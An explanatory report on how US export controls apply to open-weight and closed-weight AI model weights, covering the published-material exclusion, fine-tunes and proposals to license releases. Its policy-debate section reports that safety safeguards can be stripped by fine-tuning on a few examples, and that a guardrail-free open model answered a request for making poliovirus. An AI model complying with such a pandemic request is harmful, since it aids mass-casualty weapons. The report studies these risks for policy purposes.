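# Export Controls and Legal Access to Open-Weight and Closed-Weight AI Models

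## Export controls and the ways of studying a model

Export controls are laws that restrict the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries and, in some cases, to foreign nationals within the country. In the United States, the main rules for civilian and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. These rules are relevant to artificial intelligence because a trained model can be transferred as a file.

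The file contains the model's weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a January 2025 rule, explains where weights come from. Developers first design an architecture, an arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and write it as computer code. At that stage the outputs are largely meaningless. Training then feeds large quantities of data through the model while an algorithm adjusts its numerical parameters, the weights, so that some operations count for more than others. Rivals can often read about the architecture and code in public documents, or reverse-engineer them. Producing new weights can be much harder, and BIS chose the weights for a new control.

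Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and other people can access the model only on the developer's terms. Weights that a developer has published without restriction generally fall outside the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but this exclusion does not cover closed weights.

### Four ways of studying a model

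A researcher who downloads open weights has the whole model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, described the consequences in a 2024 report on open weights. Users can fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, and can remove its safeguards in the process. They can run it on their own machines without sharing any data with the developer. The developer can no longer see what they do or take the weights back.

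When a researcher queries a hosted model, by contrast, the weights stay on the host's server. The researcher types prompts into a web page or sends them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and receives answers. The host can monitor the researcher's use and close the account.

Some hosts give researchers access to more than a model's answers. This can include internal activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes between prompt and answer, which researchers usually need to study how it arrived at an answer. It can also include fine-tuning through an API, where the researcher supplies training data and the host keeps the altered weights. NTIA noted that users can also get around some of a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it this way, so deeper access gives researchers real power over the model even though the weights never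 leave the host.

Lastly, a developer may give closed weights to a particular researcher under an agreement. NTIA cites giving weights to vetted researchers but not the general public as an example of structured access. The researcher gets the same kind of file as someone who downloads an open model, but the legal position differs because the agreement normally forbids passing the file on.

| Way of studying the model | What reaches the researcher | Who runs the model | Can the developer withdraw access? |
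|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | The weights | The researcher, on any suitable machine | No |
| Querying a hosted model | Answers to prompts | The host | Yes, if it controls the hosting |
| Deeper hosted access | Answers, plus activations or the use of a fine-tuned copy | The host | Yes, if it controls the hosting |
| Receiving closed weights under agreement | The weights, with conditions | The researcher | Only by enforcing the agreement |

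One model can appear in several rows. For example, a university might download an open model and host it for researchers elsewhere. The university, not the developer, then decides who has access to that copy.

### The questions an exporter works through

BIS's *Part 732*, in the version of 13 May 2026, sets out the official order of analysis in steps numbered up to 29. Most of them elaborate on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. A further question, aimed at people who support weapons programs, is what else the recipient does.

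An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that it falls within BIS's jurisdiction. "Item" covers commodities, software and technology. Under BIS's *Part 734*, in the version of 17 August 2026, all items in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and some foreign-made products are subject to the EAR. A foreign-made product can be included if controlled US parts, software or technology make up more than a set share of its value, usually 10 or 25 percent depending on the destination. The foreign direct product rules also cover certain things made abroad with specified US technology or equipment.

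Published software and technology are outside the EAR, except for some encryption software and some files for making firearms. The results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish are also outside the EAR, as are items that another federal agency controls exclusively. An exporter whose item is outside the EAR can generally end the analysis there. Even for publicly available software, however, BIS still requires a US person to consider whether the activity would support weapons proliferation.

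Being subject to the EAR does not mean that an item needs a license. A ballpoint pen in Ohio, for example, is subject to the EAR but does not need a license. People confuse the two conditions often enough that BIS put a warning about it in the regulations.

The Commerce Control List describes the items that BIS has singled out for control, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* explains the opening characters of the number. A digit from 0 to 9 gives the category (4 is computers), and a letter from A to E gives the product group (D is software, E is technology). So 4E091, which BIS created in January 2025 for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, marks them as computer technology. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's note *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements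 for Advanced Computing Items to Country Group*, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind and replace the rule behind 4E091 and would not enforce the rule in the meantime. The August 2026 text of part 734 still refers to the number.

Any item that is subject to the EAR but not described by an entry on the list is classified as EAR99. In its short licensing guide, BIS associates this class with low-technology consumer goods, but the definition does not depend on how advanced an item is.

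For a listed item, the exporter then looks up the destination. Each ECCN lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The Commerce Country Chart has a column for most of these reasons and a row for each country. An X where the two meet means the export needs a license unless a license exception applies. A few entries have their own country rules instead, and the chart does not apply to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, which are covered in a separate part of the regulations.

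EAR99 items skip the chart, but they are still subject to General Prohibitions Four through Ten. Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026), a one-page version of the official flow chart, sends both EAR99 items and listed items without an X to these prohibitions, which concern conduct more than the nature of the item. Among other things, they bar unlicensed exports to prohibited recipients, for prohibited end uses or to embargoed countries, and they bar going ahead with a transaction while knowing that a violation is about to occur. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS will infer it from deliberate avoidance of the facts. If none of these prohibitions applies, the exporter can send the item as "no license required". If one does apply, the exporter will generally need a license, because most license exceptions do not override these prohibitions.

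### Export, reexport, transfer and release

All of this presupposes that something has been exported, and the legal meaning of that word is broader than shipping a crate. The definitions in part 734, again as of 17 August 2026, are these:

- An **export** is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner. Emailing a file abroad counts.
- A **deemed export** is the release or other transfer of technology or source code, but not object code, to a foreign person inside the United States.
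- A **reexport** happens when someone in one foreign country sends or takes an item that is subject to the EAR to a different foreign country. There is a deemed version of this as well, for releases abroad to a national of a third country.
- An **in-country transfer** is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country.
- A **release** happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange technology or source code with a foreign person orally or in writing.

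A Californian company that sends closed weights to a laboratory in London is exporting them. If the laboratory then sends them to Zurich, that is a reexport, and if it gives them to another institute in London, that is an in-country transfer. Whether any of these requires a license depends on the classification of the weights, the destination and the recipient.

The deemed export rule covers source code, the form of a program that programmers write, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine executes. An American can therefore give a compiled program to a foreign colleague in the next room without making a deemed export, though sending the same program to the colleague's home country would be an ordinary export. Weights fit neither category well, since programmers don't write them and compilers don't produce them. BIS placed the weights under 4E091 in product group E, which treats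 them as technology, and the deemed export rule covers technology.

Inspecting a machine counts as a "release" only if it reveals technology or source code. Storing a file abroad is not an export if the file is unclassified, is end-to-end encrypted to the required standard, and is not intentionally stored in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China). However, anyone who shares a key or password knowing that this will lead to an unauthorized release needs the same permission they would need to share the contents.

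### An unpublished file in Boston

An engineer at a company in Boston lets a Chinese colleague at the next desk read an unpublished technical file on her screen, without anything leaving the building.

If the colleague holds a green card, has become a US citizen or has protected status as a refugee, he is not a foreign person and there is no deemed export. If he is in Boston on a work visa, he is a foreign person, and the relevant country is that of his most recent citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, give the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom, and treat releases to that person as releases to the United Kingdom. So a colleague born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. In this example, the colleague has only Chinese citizenship and no permanent residency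 elsewhere.

The file is in the United States and unpublished, so it is probably subject to the EAR, unless it comes from fundamental research that the company is free to publish and intends to publish. Showing it to the colleague counts as an export only if it also contains technology or source code. Technology means information necessary for developing, producing or using an item (the full definition also covers activities such as installation and repair), so a sales forecast would not qualify. If the file holds design notes, the engineer has released technology to the colleague by letting him read them, and the law treats this as an export to China.

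Whether she needed a license depends on how the notes are classified. If they fall under an ECCN with an X for China, and no license exception is available, the company should have had a license before she turned the screen. If the notes are EAR99, she probably didn't need one, but someone still has to check the recipient and the end use. According to BIS, a visiting researcher still employed by an organization on the Entity List, its list of restricted foreign organizations, counts as that organization. A release to him can therefore need a license even when the technology is not otherwise controlled to his country.

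BIS treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague as an export because it considers working side by side in a laboratory the most effective way to pass on sensitive know-how. The rules do not forbid hiring the colleague, and the employer can get a license. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) state a policy of approving applications when there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions. The paperwork is considerable, though. Each application covers one person and needs a passport, a résumé with every gap explained, and a plan for keeping the technology from colleagues who lack permission. The standard conditions add a yearly report on the person's immigration and job status. This is a nuisance for a company with one foreign engineer, but a research center with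 visitors from thirty countries would have to think hard about which files to open at all.

### Duties that do not come from export controls

Restricted-party lists are the easiest to confuse with export controls, partly because some of them are export controls. The Entity List is part of the EAR and applies to items subject to the EAR. The Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals is part of sanctions law, which can block property and forbid dealings even when no controlled item changes hands. The government's Consolidated Screening List combines these and other lists in one search tool, so a user who finds a match has to check which list it came from to learn what the law forbids.

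AI laws are also separate from export controls. They regulate the making, supply or use of AI systems, and they can bind a company that never exports anything. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market. A BIS license does not remove those duties. Part 734 states that complying with US rules does not excuse anyone from foreign law, and that complying with foreign law does not excuse anyone from US rules.

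Contractual restrictions are set by the parties themselves. A model's license may limit what users do with the weights or whether they can redistribute them, though NTIA observed that such terms can be hard to enforce. Breaching a term gives the developer a claim against the user but is not in itself an export violation. The developer's consent also does not replace a license from BIS. However, a contract can affect whether export controls apply. If a laboratory accepts a sponsor's restrictions on publishing its results, the work may no longer count as fundamental research, and files that its staff had shared freely with foreign colleagues may become subject to the EAR.

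## When published weights fall outside US export controls

A developer who posts a model's weights on a public website, free for anyone to copy and pass on, normally takes that file out of the EAR. Section 734.7 defines "published" and covers websites as well as journals, libraries and conferences. Unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This wording is from the 13 August 2026 version of *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. BIS last amended the section in April 2024.

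### The four conditions

"Unclassified" is the easiest condition to meet. BIS's 2016 FAQ *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* defines it as information that the government has not classified under Executive Order 13526, the order on national security secrets, or under an earlier or later equivalent. A company's "confidential" stamp does not make information classified, so even a trade secret can be unclassified. Commercial weights are normally unclassified.

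The file must also be technology or software. Weights fit the EAR's categories awkwardly, but this matters little here because the exclusion for published material, in section 734.3(b)(3), covers "information and software". A note to it adds that information outside the EAR's definition of technology is generally not subject to the EAR. BIS also accepted in its 2025 rule on closed weights that a developer can publish weights in the sense of section 734.7. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, quotes the note that exempts published models from entry 4E091, and *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, reports that the entry did not control open-weight models. But a server with open weights on its drives is a commodity, and anyone shipping it abroad has to classify the hardware.

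Weights can be available to the public without having a large audience. Section 734.7's examples of publication include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences, and unlimited distribution in any form, including on public websites. The section also covers material that an author submits to co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organizers or researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends it to become public once accepted. When BIS proposed the present wording, one commenter called internet posting a loophole, because a site could be obscure and the rule set no minimum time online. Another warned of deliberate abuse. BIS replied in the Federal Register (2016) that published material is not subject to the EAR, and it added no test of prominence or duration.

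The developer doesn't need a license for the upload either. The first transmission to a foreign reader doesn't count as an ordinary export, even though the weights are still unpublished when the upload begins, because the EAR do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public. BIS stated this rule in its answer to a scientist sending a paper to a foreign journal.

Under the last condition, a file that everyone can get but nobody may pass on is not published. Copyright and ordinary property rights in the physical medium do not count as restrictions, so a library book is published even though its readers may not print copies. A publisher may also charge money, since section 734.7 allows for subscriptions that any individual can buy. For encryption source code, BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* (February 2025 version) goes further and treats code as publicly available even when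 users must agree to pay a royalty on commercial products they develop with it.

### Why the recipient stops mattering

Section 734.3 excludes published information and software from the EAR even when they are in the United States or of US origin. Under section 734.2, in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (17 August 2026), items outside the EAR "are not affected by these regulations". An exporter of published weights therefore does not need to find an ECCN or check the destination country. The Entity List does not cover the file either, because it restricts only items subject to the EAR. A student in Tehran, an engineer at a listed Chinese company and a Chinese visitor in Boston can all download the same file without anyone making a controlled export. Sanctions are a separate body of law, covered in a later section.

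A license exception gives less freedom than falling outside the EAR, because the item remains subject to the EAR and the exception permits only certain exports, under conditions. eCFR's *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, in the version of 8 June 2026, allows an exporter to send mass-market software, the kind that shops sell from stock to anyone, to most of the world without a license. The exception excludes Country Group E:1, which covers countries that the US government designates as supporters of terrorism, whereas published software has no such list of excluded destinations.

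BIS explains this approach in its discussion of patents, reasoning that export controls could not restrict access to information that anyone can obtain from the public record and pass on. The same is true of a weights file that thousands of people have already copied. The next section covers whether the government could still change the rule for AI models.

### Forms and license terms

Some developers require people to fill in a form before downloading a model's weights. For example, Stability AI requires contact details and agreement to a license for the weights of its image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, according to the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are. If everyone who fills in the form gets the file, the form probably does not prevent publication. Section 734.7 allows publication by subscription, which also requires people to identify themselves, and BIS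 treats a library as open to the public even if it controls entry to guard against theft. The situation would be different if an employee reviewed requests and refused some, or if the site blocked visitors from certain countries, because part of the public could then not get the file. This reasoning is by analogy, because BIS's answers do not mention download forms.

License terms are harder to assess. A term matters under section 734.7 if it limits passing the file on. A developer's claim that a model is open source doesn't help much. Osborne, Liu and colleagues (2024), who proposed a system for ranking models by openness, observed that some producers make this claim while using restrictive licenses.

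Many license terms do not restrict redistribution. Stability AI's license, as excerpted in ConductAtlas' *Stability AI Model License*, forbids using a core model or its outputs "to create a 'new' model architecture", but this term does not stop a user from giving the file to someone else. On the wording of section 734.7, it therefore does not prevent the weights from counting as published. A ban on military use or a fee for large companies should not prevent this either.

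License terms about particular users or countries are harder to assess. A license that forbids anyone who downloads the weights to send copies to a named country plainly looks like a restriction on further dissemination. The developer's best answer is that copyright owners can always refuse permission to copy, and BIS has accepted that copyright does not prevent publication. A license that lets people share a file with most of the world gives them more freedom to copy than the copyright notice in a library book does. But a license can also be a contract, and a promise not to pass something on is the usual way of keeping technical information private. BIS's 2016 answers cover copyright and property rights but not contracts of this kind, so the point is unsettled. A facility that wants to rely on the exclusion would do better to choose a model whose license allows redistribution to anyone.

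Some licenses let anyone redistribute a file freely as long as they include the license text. Conventional open source software often comes with this condition, and the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* holds that the foundation's open source software is published under section 734.7. Weights released on the same terms should presumably be treated the same way.

### Weights for approved academics

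A developer may offer weights to academics it approves, on condition that they don't share them. These weights are clearly not published, however many academics receive them, because the condition restricts further dissemination.

If the developer drops the condition but still approves each recipient, the question is whether approved academics are "the public". Older versions of section 734.7 were more favorable to the developer. The text in *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from COGR, an association of research universities, counted material as published if it was available for general distribution "to a community of persons interested in the subject matter", such as people in one scientific discipline. The current section omits those words, although in 2016 BIS described the proposed replacement as having the same scope.

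BIS also considers a conference open even if organizers limit attendance to leading researchers, provided that all technically qualified members of the public are eligible, that the organizers select on competence, experience or responsibility, and that attendees may take notes. A developer could argue that a download program run on the same basis is open too. The argument is plausible but weak, because BIS was writing about in-person talks, and a developer that chose recipients by nationality or employer could not rely on the comparison at all. Unless the developer has an opinion from BIS, it should treat weights released this way as unpublished.

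### Leaked and withdrawn weights

Section 734.7 does not specify who must make material available, so it is unclear whether closed weights count as published if a thief posts them on a public website. A commenter noted in 2016 that the definition did not seem to address posting by someone other than the rightful owner. BIS agreed in the Federal Register but replied only that other laws and regulations address such cases. It did not make the owner's consent a condition, nor did it confirm that leaked material falls outside the EAR.

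Read literally, the section supports the view that leaked weights are published once anyone can download them. BIS has taken a similar position on broken agreements. A scientist may export a paper for an open conference even if releasing it violates an agreement with a government sponsor, though the sponsor can still enforce the agreement. But that scientist wrote the paper, and if theft had the same effect, a thief could cancel a national security control by posting the file. It seems very unlikely that BIS would accept this for weights it regarded as dangerous, so the question is open. The answer is clearer for stolen weights received privately, which are not published because they have not reached the public. A laboratory that finds leaked weights online also has to consider trade secret and computer crime law, which is reason enough to leave the weights alone.

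If a developer withdraws a model's weights but copies remain on other public sites, the case for treating the weights as published is very strong. The definition of "published" covers material that "has been made" available and does not require that it stay online, and BIS declined to add a minimum duration when a commenter raised the point. NTIA has also pointed out that a developer cannot take back copies that other people already hold. The case is weaker if every public copy has disappeared and the developer later sends the file to someone under a secrecy agreement, a situation that BIS's published answers don't cover. A dated record of the original release and its license would be useful evidence for a researcher who wants to keep using a withdrawn model.

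### Foreign weights and private fine-tunes

Downloading a Chinese open-weight model to a server in Virginia does not bring it under the EAR, because the exclusion for published material applies even to items located in the United States. eCFR's *§ 732.2 Steps regarding scope of the EAR*, in the version of 8 June 2026, expressly places publicly available foreign technology and software outside the EAR. Without that exclusion, the server's location would be enough to bring the model under the EAR. BIS confirms that even wholly foreign technology stored in encrypted form on a US server is subject to the EAR while it is there.

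Unpublished foreign weights are subject to the EAR while they are in the United States. If a Paris laboratory stores its private weights in Virginia, sending them back to Paris is an export from the United States, even if it needs no license. However, storage alone does not give the weights US origin, so it does not keep them subject to the EAR after they return to Paris.

Publishing a model does not take private fine-tunes of it out of the EAR. Suppose a university trains a published model further on unpublished chemistry data and keeps the result on its own machines. The original model is still published, but the new weights are not, because they have never been available to the public. BIS's *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR* applies the same reasoning to encryption products. A product is not publicly available merely because it incorporates public open source code, and BIS evaluates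 the new product as a whole.

Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights untouched and produce a small separate file of adjustments, known as a LoRA. In a BIS example, a company adapts a civil aircraft switch for use in a military aircraft. The technology common to both switches keeps its civil classification, and only the additional technology needed for the military version gets the stricter classification. By analogy, the public model remains outside the EAR, but the unpublished LoRA is subject to it. Where training has changed the original weights throughout, nobody can separate the old part from the new, so the exporter has to assess the whole file.

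Fine-tuning controlled weights doesn't remove the controls either. Under a note in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the unenforced rule behind 4E091, the foreign-made weights in that entry included versions that had been fine-tuned or quantized (stored at lower numerical precision to save memory).

Being subject to the EAR need not burden the university much. If its chemistry model is EAR99, most transfers will need only a check of the recipient, destination and end use. The university can also publish the new weights, which takes them out of the EAR just as publication did for the original weights. Before publication, the separate exclusion for fundamental research may apply.

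### Encryption software and firearm files

Section 734.7 has two exceptions, under which material can be public and still subject to the EAR. Neither mentions AI.

Paragraph (b) covers encryption software under ECCN 5D002. BIS controls this software because it can conceal information, not because of any ideas it may convey. This is why encryption source code can be subject to the EAR in electronic form even though a printed book of the same code is not.

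Publicly available encryption source code under 5D002 is nevertheless excluded from the EAR if it meets section 742.15(b), and the compiled program is excluded if its source code meets that section. If the code uses standard cryptography, the publisher has nothing further to do. If it uses "non-standard cryptography", meaning proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognized standards body has adopted, the publisher must email BIS and the government's encryption coordinator the code's web address or a copy of the code. A publisher who sent the address must email again if it changes, and one who sent a copy must email again if the cryptography changes.

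The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains that BIS narrowed this duty in 2021 and had previously required notices for many more kinds of encryption software. The foundation adds that open source projects rarely contain non-standard cryptography, because a method generally stops being non-standard once it is published. BIS's page on encryption items still describes the email as a condition for publicly available source code in general, and the June 2026 text of section 732.2 still directs readers to section 740.13(e), which is now empty.

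Weights that produce text or images don't normally encrypt anything, so this exception should rarely affect them, but it may affect software released with them. For example, a program that encrypts traffic between users and the model remains subject to the EAR if it falls under 5D002 and the developer publishes only the compiled version, without the source code. If the program instead qualifies as mass-market software, the developer can classify it as such, submit any report that BIS requires, and then make it a free public download outside the EAR.

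Under paragraph (c), some files for making firearms remain subject to the EAR even when they are public. The paragraph covers software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, under ECCNs 0A501, 0A506, 0A507 and 0A509. It applies if the file is posted on the internet in an electronic format such as G-code, a language of instructions for machine tools, and is ready to load into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment. Notifying BIS does not release the file from the EAR, so the person posting it has to classify it and get any license it needs.

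A language model that can discuss gun design is not a file of this kind, because nobody can load its weights into a 3D printer and print a receiver. A ready-to-print file in a public training dataset could be one, and whoever releases the dataset would then have to remove it or deal with it separately.

### What US persons still may not do

A foreign person who has established that a file is publicly available has nothing further to check. Under the steps in section 732.2, a US person must also consider General Prohibition Seven, which concerns support for weapons programs and military intelligence. Section 744.6 gives the details.

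Learn Export Compliance's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons' Activities Under the Biden Administration* describes US persons as citizens, permanent residents, protected individuals such as refugees, and companies incorporated in the United States, including their foreign branches. The EAR's definition also includes anyone physically in the United States, so a visiting researcher can be both a foreign person under the deemed export rule and a US person under section 744.6.

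Under eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the version of 13 August 2026, a US person needs a license to "support" any of the following:

- nuclear explosive devices in or by most countries, apart from those on a list of exempt countries;
- missiles in or by countries in Country Groups D:4 or E:2;
- chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world;
- whole plants for making certain chemical weapons precursors, outside the countries of the Australia Group, an export control partnership;
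- military-intelligence end uses or end users in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or the countries in Groups E:1 and E:2.

The definition of support expressly covers items outside the EAR. A US person supports a listed activity by sending such an item from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within one, while knowing the recipient will use it for that activity. Arranging the transfer for someone else also counts, as does performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit the activity. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't Forget Expansion Under US Export Controls of Restrictions on US Persons* traces the detailed definition to a March 2021 expansion of the rules.

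Section 744.6 also limits US persons' work on advanced chip manufacturing in China and other countries under US arms embargoes, but BIS excluded published information and software from those limits. It wrote no such exclusion for the weapons and military-intelligence limits, which strongly suggests that they apply even when the information or software is published.

An American engineer who takes a contract to adapt a published model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency needs a license, even though the agency could download the model without her, because her work is a service to a listed end user. BIS would review her application with a presumption of denial. For nuclear, missile, chemical and biological work, it will deny an application if the support would make a material contribution. An American who teaches a public course on the same model would not face comparable restrictions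 if she has no reason to think that anyone in the course works for such an agency or program.

It is less clear how these limits apply to the release of the weights themselves. Section 744.6 does not address public releases directly. A developer that posts a model for everyone usually has no contract with a weapons program and does not know of a particular one that will use it. But the phrase "may assist or benefit" is broad, and a developer might know that military agencies download popular models. The risk is greater for a developer that posts the weights so that a known military-intelligence user can download them.

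BIS can also notify a particular US person that an activity needs a license because it could involve this kind of support. This power applies to what the person does, so it can cover work on published weights. By contrast, section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a license where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence, but only for items subject to the EAR. BIS could not use it to stop someone from sending published weights abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies this section as one of two legal grounds for the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

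Outside these limits, helping a foreign colleague with a published model is mostly unregulated. BIS does not control services as such, apart from proliferation-related work, servicing items involved in a violation, and dealings with people barred from export transactions by a BIS denial order. But a developer that publishes its weights may keep its training code and engineering notes private. An employee who explains those notes to a foreign colleague may be releasing unpublished technology, even if the conversation began with a question about the public model.

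## Whether the United States could control published weights

The exclusion for published weights is a regulation, so BIS could try to rewrite it without waiting for Congress. Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026), a hostile account in a libertarian magazine, describes a coalition of foreign policy hawks and safety activists that wants to stop companies from running open-weight models on their own computers. A more moderate case for control would run like this:

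1. Some open weights carry dangerous capabilities, or soon will.
2. Nobody can undo a release.
3. Rivals of the United States can download whatever American developers post.
4. The government should therefore license releases, so that the developer of a sufficiently capable model needs permission before posting its weights.

### The case for licensing releases

Much of the evidence of danger from open models concerns the removal of safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a pathogen, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found these safeguards easier to remove from open models. A few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough, according to UK AI Security Institute research cited in Vinicius Santana Gomes's *The Open Weight Paradox* (2026). MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight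 Models*, describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon told a Chinese open model without guardrails that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, though MacCarthy does not say whether the answer was correct.

Such an answer matters only if people couldn't easily get it elsewhere. Gomes points to an experiment in which Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards from both the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model Llama 2. As few as ten training examples were enough, and the attack through OpenAI's API cost less than 20 cents. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI can look for such training jobs and close the account, which nobody can do with a downloaded file.

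*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models as of July 2025, but warns against reading this as evidence of safety. It also cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by roughly 5 to 22 months. Such a lag lets governments see a capability in a closed model before it appears in one that anyone can download. Governments may have less warning now. A September 2026 analysis in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, put Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, within one generation of the American frontier.

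Releasing a model's weights is permanent. Open weights have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. A developer that discovers a flaw can post a corrected version, but users don't have to adopt it. MacCarthy replies that the law can still make a model much harder to get. People usually need a platform such as Hugging Face to find weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and a US ban can reach those companies. He expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary businesses would avoid them. That is less reassuring about terrorists. His argument is also less convincing for small models than for large ones, because free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already run compressed models on consumer hardware, as Gomes notes.

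Rivals can download American weights. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's open models even though Meta's license prohibited it. But withholding weights from a rival achieves little if the rival has models of similar quality. In January 2025, despite US restrictions on the chips it could buy, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that it said matched leading closed systems. Moonshot followed by releasing the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026.

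Keeping a model's weights closed doesn't keep all of its capability in the United States either. In distillation, a developer sends a hosted model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Lawfare reported that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale.

### The 2024 federal report and what has changed

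Under an executive order from President Biden, NTIA studied powerful general-purpose models with widely available weights. It concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them, but it did not rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, had urged restraint in its comments to the agency. CDT (2024) expected open models to bring benefits like those of open source software and warned that the government might have to tailor any measures to satisfy the First Amendment.

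Much of the background to that report has changed. Its overview gave seven examples of developers that had released open weights, none of them Chinese. In January 2025, BIS issued its control on closed weights, which is now unenforced, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's closed models. A month later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" in response to Chinese distillation.

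Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations answered with an open letter against broad restrictions on open models. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed late and Anthropic did not sign. According to MacCarthy, the administration's voluntary safety review of new models apparently excludes open-weight models. However, the government has not released the framework for that review, and Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders don't know which models the review covers.

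### Whether BIS could amend the exclusion

BIS has narrowed the exclusion before. In 2020 it decided that ready-to-print firearm files would stay subject to the EAR even after someone posted them online, and it could adopt a similar rule for weights. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Cremean (2026) puts at the center of the debate over controlling AI exports. The Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules, so BIS could act quickly, without first seeking public comment.

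Amending section 734.7 would only bring published weights within BIS's jurisdiction. Most transfers would still need no license until BIS wrote a license requirement, such as a new entry on the Commerce Control List. Entry 4E091 currently exempts published models, so it wouldn't impose one.

Writing the entry would be harder than it was for firearm files. A printable receiver has one function, which an official can see by opening the file. Weights have many harmless uses, and nobody can identify a dangerous ability by reading the numbers. BIS would have to rely on something measurable, such as training compute or safety test results. Gomes warns that thresholds based on training compute miss smaller models and cheap modifications, including the fine-tuning that removes safeguards. The entry would also have to specify how much access makes a model open, because openness comes in degrees. For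 that reason, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) prefer the term "open spectrum AI" to "open source AI" in *Untangling AI Openness*.

If BIS amended the EAR to remove the exclusion for every model above some threshold, a university in Michigan with a Chinese open model on its servers might need a license to send the file to a colleague in London, even though the colleague could download it from a Chinese website. For American weights, the EAR would also cover later transfers abroad.

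Websites would have a bigger problem, because they could no longer offer a controlled file to anonymous visitors. An essay in Just Security, another publication on national security law, argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, "destroying the core of open access". It also notes that such controls do little about misuse inside the United States. This seems a serious objection if the danger is a homemade pathogen, since an American can misuse a model as easily as a foreigner can.

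### Licensing only the first release

BIS could instead require a license only when a developer first posts the weights. After a licensed release, the weights would count as published and anyone could copy them, as they can now. The email notice required for non-standard encryption code is a milder rule of this kind, which also binds only the publisher.

BIS would still have to change the regulations, because the EAR do not currently cover the upload that makes weights public. BIS sometimes notifies a company in an is-informed letter that certain of its exports now need a license. Under the current rules, such a letter could stop a developer from sending unpublished weights to a foreign laboratory, but it probably couldn't stop a public upload.

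This approach would let BIS regulate a handful of known developers instead of millions of downloaders. It would do nothing about Moonshot, which trains and releases its models outside the United States. It would also depend heavily on deterrence, because BIS could punish a developer that posted weights without a license, but the copies would stay in circulation. Restricting the copies as well would bring back the problems of the broader amendment.

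### What the encryption cases decided

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get permission before they speak. If weights are speech, requiring a license to publish them would be a prior restraint. The closest precedents date from the 1990s, when the United States controlled encryption software as a munition.

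Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, developed an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him share the source code or a paper describing it, and he sued. The district court held that both were speech and suggested that even object code was protected language.

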